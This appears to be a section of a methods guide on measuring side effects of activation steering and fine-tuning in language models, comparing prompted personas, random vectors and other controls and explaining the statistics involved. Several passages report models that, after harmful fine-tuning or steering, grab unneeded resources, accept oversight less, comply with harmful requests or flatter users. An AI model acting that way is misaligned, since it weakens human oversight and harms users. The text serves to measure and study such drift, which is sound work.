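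### Personality traits at nearly equal strength

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to matching trait strength in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, although they did not aim to. They used LoRA training and prompts containing examples to give two small models each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In Gemma-2-2B, they also used steering vectors. A classifier scored how reliably the answers showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1.

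In some cases, two methods happened to produce nearly the same gain. The bias score comes from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and a positive change means more stereotyped answers.

| Model and trait | Method | Trait gain | Change in MMLU accuracy | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, agreeableness | Prompt | 0.50 | −0.07 | −0.3 |
| | Steering | 0.44 | −0.45 | −29.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, neuroticism | Prompt | 0.97 | −0.08 | +7.3 |
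| | LoRA | 0.95 | −0.15 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, conscientiousness | Prompt | 0.83 | −0.04 | +10.3 |
| | LoRA | 0.84 | +0.01 | +8.3 |

Steering Gemma toward agreeableness lowered its MMLU accuracy by 45 points. The prompted persona was slightly more agreeable but lost only 7 points, so agreeableness can explain little of the damage. After a 45-point drop, a model that started below 70% would score worse than random guessing, which gets 25%. The vector probably kept the model from giving usable answers.

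Comparing an edited model with a prompted persona can help show whether a change in bias score comes from the trait or from the edit. For neuroticism, the prompt and the LoRA adapter moved Gemma's bias score in opposite directions, which the trait alone can't explain. For conscientiousness, the two methods moved Llama's score by similar amounts, which is consistent with an effect of the trait. The LoRA adapter's spillover there is +8.3 when measured against the unedited model and −2.0 when measured against the prompted persona.

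These pairs call for caution because Handa and colleagues measured each method against its own baseline run. They avoided comparing runs for Llama because the baselines differed. The trait score also has a ceiling, so two models can both score close to 1 for neuroticism even when one sounds mildly anxious and the other sounds panicked.

Even the 7 points that Gemma lost when prompted may have little to do with agreeableness. The loss was between 6 and 8 points for all five traits, as one would expect if the long prompt caused it. A neutral prompt of the same length would show whether it did. An effect of a particular trait should depend on which trait is changed and in which direction. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that making models less conscientious worsened their results on MMLU and on tests of truthfulness, ethics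 and sycophancy.

### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of steering with prompting. It applies a set of tests called SteerScope to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods steer activations. The other four are LoRA, ordinary fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting.

Each method had to make the model's answers express a given concept. The 500 concepts came from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and included kinds of text, code and math, so the study is about the content of answers more than values. A judge scored how well each answer expressed the concept from 0 to 2. Yang and colleagues also measured 11 possible side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, math and truthfulness and changes in bias and refusals. They divided each change by the range of its scale and averaged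 the 11 results into a composite.

In the main prompting condition, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept. In both models and at every steering strength tested, no activation steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than these instructions did without also causing a greater composite side effect.

The table shows results for four of the methods in the 2B model. Both columns show changes from the unedited model on two-point scales. Instruction degradation is the drop in how well an answer addresses the user's request.

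| Method | Concept gain | Instruction degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 |
| A-PSR (learned steering that imitates a prompt's effect) | 1.312 | 0.484 |
| DiffMean (average-difference vector, as in CAA) | 0.314 | 0.265 |

DiffMean achieved a third of the concept gain that prompting did and lost more than twice as much relevance, so weakening the prompt to match DiffMean's concept gain would probably only widen the gap in relevance. SteerScope also includes a shuffled-label vector, which had a concept gain of 0.001 and a degradation of 0.012. Comparison with that vector suggests that DiffMean's loss of relevance comes from expressing the concept, but comparison with the prompt shows that a model can express the concept more strongly with less than half the loss.

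LoRA and A-PSR are harder to judge because they expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, which may explain their extra loss of relevance. Dividing each loss by its gain doesn't solve this, since side effects often grow faster than the target effect. A fair comparison would reduce A-PSR's strength until its concept gain was also 0.957. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of most steering methods but tested each prompt at a single strength, so it is unknown how much relevance a prompt with a gain of 1.312 would lose.

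The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice between prompting and steering. The second prompting condition used one fixed sentence, which told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. In the 9B model, this produced very different results:

| Method in Gemma-2-9B | Concept gain | Instruction degradation | Fluency degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
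| Fixed-sentence prompt | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |

A-PSR and the fixed sentence produced nearly the same concept gain, but A-PSR lost less than half as much relevance and more fluency. A researcher who used only the fixed sentence could have concluded that steering keeps answers more relevant than prompting does, and could have concluded the opposite with the tailored prompts. This is why the procedure calls for several prompts.

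The overall result also depends slightly on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8% of cases no other method beat the tailored prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model.

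### Steering and prompting in summaries

Braun and colleagues compared the methods on a more practical task, summarization. They used average-difference vectors and prompts to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty of summaries in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The neutral prompt asked for a summary of a certain length, and the other prompts added a few words, such as a request for simple language.

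These are the results for news articles in the smallest Llama model:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt for the property | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

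In their tests, Braun and colleagues found that steering gave stronger control than prompting, at least in small models, and that prompting preserved quality better. Most of the difference in quality appeared at strengths where steering also changed some properties far more than the prompt did. At strength 1, steering had about the same effect as the prompt on topic, sentiment and reading difficulty, and it did little damage to quality. In a check on 250 summaries, a judge model rated fluency at 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2. The two methods would probably look much more alike if they were compared at a steering strength that matched the prompt's effect.

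The prompts worked better in larger models, where they were as effective as steering. The same wording can therefore produce a weaker persona in a small model than in a large one, so researchers have to repeat the matching for every model.

### When the persona is an unfair control

A safety-trained model may refuse to adopt a harmful trait. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, prompts for toxic summaries mostly failed, and the smallest Llama model reached a toxicity of only 0.01. If the model never adopts the persona, the persona has no side effects, so all of the edit's effects will seem specific to the edit. In one Llama model, combining a prompt with moderate steering produced toxic text when neither worked alone, but this combination is a poor control because it includes part of the edit.

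Some traits are hard to induce by prompting. In Handa and colleagues' study, prompting raised Llama's agreeableness score by 0.32, while LoRA training raised it by 0.95. A researcher can weaken the edit until it matches the prompted persona, but the result then applies to the weakened edit. If side effects accelerate as the edit gets stronger, as they did with the summaries, finding none at 0.32 is weak evidence that there are none at 0.95.

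A prompt's influence can also fade. *Persona Cartography* lowered Llama-3.1-8B's openness in three ways and tracked it over 15-turn conversations. Openness drifted back to its original level with a system prompt, but stayed low throughout with a LoRA adapter or a cap on certain activations. The three methods did not start at equal strength, so these results don't rank them, but a persona that matches an edit in the first answer may not match it in the fifteenth. Researchers who study long conversations should score the trait at every turn or repeat the instruction.

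The opposite problem is that a prompted model may exaggerate its persona. *Personascope*, a post on how deeply models adopt personas, notes that a model prompted or trained to be Voldemort will confidently introduce itself as him. That doesn't show how far the persona changes the rest of its behavior. A model told to be agreeable may play an exaggerated character who praises everything. It would then flatter more than an agreeable model needs to, and using it as the comparison for the edited model would hide real spillover. Using milder prompts and reading some of the answers both help.

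Two models can also be agreeable in different ways. *Persona Cartography* defines agreeableness to include trust, compliance and altruism. Its model trained to be less agreeable complied with more harmful requests, even though less compliance would mean fewer. If a prompt brings out compliance and an edit brings out altruism, the two models can have equal agreeableness scores but respond to harmful requests in opposite ways. Scoring each part of the trait separately would show the difference.

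Finally, prompted and steered models that match on one set of questions may not match on another. In SteerScope's 2B model, a steering method called FLAS had a concept gain of 1.061 on English prompts, close to prompting's 0.957. On prompts in four other languages, its gain fell to 0.465, while prompting's rose slightly to 1.029. The match may also fail when a researcher moves from open questions to an exam. A prompted model can drop its persona on multiple-choice questions that don't call for one, whereas a steering vector usually acts on every token. If the steered model then scores lower, that is a real disadvantage of steering for anyone who deploys it, but the two models may no longer have been equally agreeable during the exam.

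## Calculating spillover under different controls

The same answers can give different figures for spillover, depending on which control a researcher subtracts. Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a developer builds a steering vector for agreeableness and measures how often the model flatters the user. The developer uses one vector for each kind of control vector, and the model answers 500 questions once under each condition. The steered model flatters the user in 32% of its answers.

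| Control | Flattery | Spillover (points) | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 20% | 12 | 7 to 17 | How much more flattery will users see with the vector switched on? |
| Norm-matched random vector | 23% | 9 | 3 to 15 | How much more does it cause than an equally long push in an arbitrary direction? |
| KL-matched random vector | 25% | 7 | 1 to 13 | How much more does it cause than an arbitrary push that changes unrelated output as much? |
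| Unrelated-concept vector | 27% | 5 | −1 to 11 | How much more does it cause than steering toward some other concept? |
| Prompted persona of equal trait strength | 30% | 2 | −4 to 8 | How much more does it cause than making the model equally agreeable with a prompt? |

The 12 points can't be divided into shares for disturbance, agreeableness and the vector itself, because the controls do not build on one another. A persona doesn't contain the disturbance that a random vector causes, and the two effects may overlap or interact when a vector produces both. The KL-matched vector raises flattery by 5 points, from 20% to 25%, and the persona raises it by 10 points, from 20% to 30%. Subtracting both from the 12 points would leave −3 points for the vector itself.

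### How uncertain is each difference?

The intervals in the table treat all answers as independent. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two flattery rates and each condition has $n$ answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For rates of 32% and 25% with 500 answers each, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the 7-point difference. The interval for the unrelated-concept vector just includes zero, while the one for the KL-matched vector just excludes it. The flattery rates of these two controls differ by only 2 points, but a reader could take the intervals to mean that the controls disagree.

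The developer can narrow the intervals without collecting any more answers, because both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each question first and then averaging. Suppose the answers under the agreeableness vector and the unrelated-concept vector compare as follows:

| | Unrelated vector: flattery | Unrelated vector: no flattery |
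|---|---|---|
| **Agreeableness vector: flattery** | 95 | 65 |
| **Agreeableness vector: no flattery** | 40 | 300 |

The spillover is still $(65 - 40)/500$, or 5 points. But on 395 questions the two models did the same thing, so only the other 105 contribute to the difference. The standard error falls from 2.9 to 2.0 points and the interval narrows from −1 to 11 to about 1 to 9. In general,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

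where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, here 0.5. Pairing helps only if the models tend to flatter on the same questions.

Randomness in the answers lowers this correlation, since a model may flatter the user on one attempt and not on the next. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the problem. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a single model's score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can cut it further, but never by more than two thirds in total. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also separates noise in the answers from noise in the choice of questions, and reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

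However, repeated answers to the same question should not count as new questions. If the 500 answers came from 100 questions, each worded five ways, answers to the same question would tend to agree and the true interval would be wider. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage. If the variance tripled in the example, the interval for the 7-point figure would run from −3 to 17. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements established statistical methods for comparisons of this kind.

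Control vectors also differ from one another. Suppose the true flattery rates of KL-matched vectors have a standard deviation of 3 points. A developer who tests one vector and wants to generalize to all of them must add this variation to the variation between answers, so the interval of 1 to 13 widens to about −1 to 15. Averaging over 20 vectors reduces the added standard deviation to 0.7 points, which brings the interval back to about 1 to 13.

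Fine-tuning adds this kind of variation to both the edited model and the control, because each depends on a random seed. With one run of each and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, a 7-point spillover has an interval of about −3 to 17. Resampling the test questions doesn't measure the variation between seeds. Domingues and colleagues report an interval of only 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B's overall misalignment shift, but they trained the model once per dataset and resampled only the test items, so they warn that their intervals understate the total uncertainty.

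### Ranking the edit among its controls

An interval around the average of 20 control vectors shows whether the agreeableness vector differs from that average. It does not show how often a control vector would do as well. For that, the developer can use the same rank test as SteerCheck:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of control vectors and $k$ is the number whose effect is at least as extreme as the real vector's. If one of 20 KL-matched vectors raises flattery to 33%, then $p = 2/21$, or 0.095. If none reaches 32%, then $p = 1/21$, or 0.048, which is the smallest value possible with 20 vectors.

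Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. The real vector is one of the 21 vectors being ranked. Using $k/20$ instead would count both $k = 0$ and $k = 1$ as significant at the 5% level, even though one of these values would occur by chance 9.5% of the time.

The developer has to decide in advance what "extreme" means. If a drop in flattery would matter as much as a rise, each vector's score should be the absolute difference between its flattery rate and the unedited model's 20%. Ties count toward $k$.

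Testing many behaviors takes more draws, because the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of behaviors. With ten behaviors, each needs $p \le 0.005$, which takes at least 199 draws. The added 1 in the p-value formula also matters more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a test of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. Without the added 1, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and no correction would remove them because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

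Large surveys often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the findings instead of the chance of any false finding. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. With $q = 0.05$, about 5% of the accepted results should be false on average. Ong and colleagues applied this procedure to every pair of steered and measured behaviors. Gemma-3-4B has 52 × 66 = 3,432 pairs, so an uncorrected 5% threshold would have flagged about 172 of them even if steering had no side effects.

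Their p-values came from variation between prompts. If they had come from a rank test with 20 control draws, the real vector would have had to outrank all 20 on at least 63 of the 66 behaviors before the same procedure accepted any of them.

### When the disposition-drift instrument calls a change real

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies much of this to value changes after fine-tuning. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The main comparisons use a paired training set, so the control is the same model trained on correct answers to the same questions.

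One set of 30 test questions, each worded six ways, measures self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy its task does not need. A second set of the same size measures acceptance of human oversight, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not.

Drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers between a fine-tuned model and its control. Kaplan pairs the answers and draws 30 questions at random with replacement, keeping all wordings of a question together. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a 95% interval, and a change counts as real if that interval excludes zero.

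To check this threshold, Kaplan had 40 model versions answer everything twice and compared each version with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the intervals should exclude zero by chance. Two of the 40 did on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. This supports the threshold for repeated answers in the same session, but not for other sources of variation. For example, the same unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower in a later session on another server, and the interval (−5.6 to −0.3) excluded zero.

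Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this is about 3 points for Qwen when it reasons before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. By the same rule, the comparison with the unrelated-concept vector in the agreeableness example can reliably detect only differences of at least 8 points, or 5.7 points with pairing, so it would often miss a true spillover of 5 points.

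The threshold applies only to the settings of the test. The table shows self-interest drift in Qwen, in percentage points:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At 75% harmful answers, the test shows no drift when the model reasons and a very large drift when the same weights are run without reasoning. A spillover figure for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the paper states how much reasoning the model could do.

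### Three errors

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that there is no spillover. The 5-point estimate, with an interval of −1 to 11, is compatible with no spillover but also with 11 points of it. In Kaplan's experiment, training with 25% harmful answers lowered Qwen's score by 4.7 points when it answered without reasoning, and the interval included zero. Since larger shares of harmful answers caused steadily larger drops, the drop at 25% was probably real too.

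To argue that spillover is absent or negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter and shows that the whole 90% interval lies closer to zero than that. Suppose the developer would ignore any difference below 5 points. The 2-point difference from the persona has a 90% interval of about −3 to 7, so the developer can't claim that the vector adds flattery beyond the trait, or that any added flattery is negligible. If the estimate stayed at 2 points, about 1,300 unpaired answers per condition would be enough to show that the difference is negligible.

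Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used such a test to show that vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces, have nearly the same effect. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each framework. Before seeing the test results, Xu and Sun set 1/12 as the smallest useful difference between the two vectors' effects on the intended framework. Across three models with six configurations each, the upper limit of the difference was below two thirds of that threshold. Prompts for the two frameworks separated the scores by at least 0.75, so the scoring was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

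An equivalence claim requires an interval that lies entirely within the range defined as negligible. Nadaf tested whether removing one direction from a model's weights would reduce misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray bad characters. The interval was first calculated from 195 and 120 test rows, which seemed enough to call any such advantage negligible. But these rows came from only 75 prompts and 24 items. When the interval was recalculated on that basis, it extended beyond the range Nadaf had defined as negligible, so the result showed only that the test had not detected an effect.

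Another error is to choose the control after seeing the results. In the agreeableness example, a critic could truthfully report 12 points of spillover while the vector's developer truthfully reported 2. Choosing afterward also lets random error bias the result. If all five controls had the same true flattery rate of 25%, with independent answers, the lowest measured rate would be about 2 points too low on average.

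In Kaplan's data, the control that gives the larger effect can vary by behavior. The comparisons below are for Qwen trained only on harmful answers.

| Behavior | Drop from the unedited model | Drop from the model trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (with reasoning) | 24.8 points | 16.3 points |
| Declining unneeded resources (without reasoning) | 38.0 points | 42.9 points |

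Someone who chose the control separately for each row could report the larger figure both times. Naming the main control before the experiment and reporting the others alongside it prevents this. Luo and colleagues also kept a record of every failed or aborted run. Choosing behaviors after seeing results exaggerates effects in the same way. Kaplan chose self-interest because it had dropped by about 18 points in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the main experiment and found a drop of 12 points.

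The third error is to drop incoherent answers from only one condition. Checking for coherence can prevent misclassification. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), for example, describes a detector that searches for refusal phrases and therefore counts gibberish as "not refusing". But suppose 100 of the 500 answers under the agreeableness vector are gibberish and none of those count as flattery. Dropping them raises the flattery rate from 160 out of 500 (32%) to 160 out of 400 (40%). If the KL-matched control keeps all its answers, the calculated spillover grows from 7 to 15 points.

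Both conditions need the same filter, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because steering produces more of the answers that the filter removes. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports significantly more discarded outputs with activation steering than with its own method. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points, leaving a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set to score.

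Keeping every answer in the denominator can also mislead. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the share of 313 prompts that received a misaligned answer rose to 37.4% as steering got stronger, then fell to 0% at the highest strength. Only 4 of the 313 answers at that strength were coherent, so the 0% doesn't show that the model had become safe again. None of those 4 was misaligned, but with so few answers, the true rate among coherent answers could be as high as about 60%.

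It is safer to treat incoherence as a separate result, as *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) does, and to calculate how much the missing answers could matter. The rate under the agreeableness vector would be 52% if all 100 gibberish answers had been flattering and 32% if none had. If the KL-matched control had 10 gibberish answers, putting its rate between 25% and 27%, the spillover would be between 5 and 27 points before any allowance for chance.

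### What a paper should report

Readers can recalculate spillover against another control if a paper gives:

- the number of answers and the raw score on every behavior for the edited model, the unedited model and each control
- the scores question by question, with repeated answers and rewordings marked as such
- a separate result for every control vector and training seed, with its dose and how the researchers matched it
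- the strength of the intended trait in every condition, including the prompted persona
- the number of incoherent, refused and missing answers in every condition, and the rule for handling them
- the judge, its scoring threshold, and the sampling and reasoning settings (Gupta and colleagues got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% by rescoring the same answers with different judges and threshold rules)
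- the main control and the full list of behaviors tested, with a note of which choices the researchers made before seeing results
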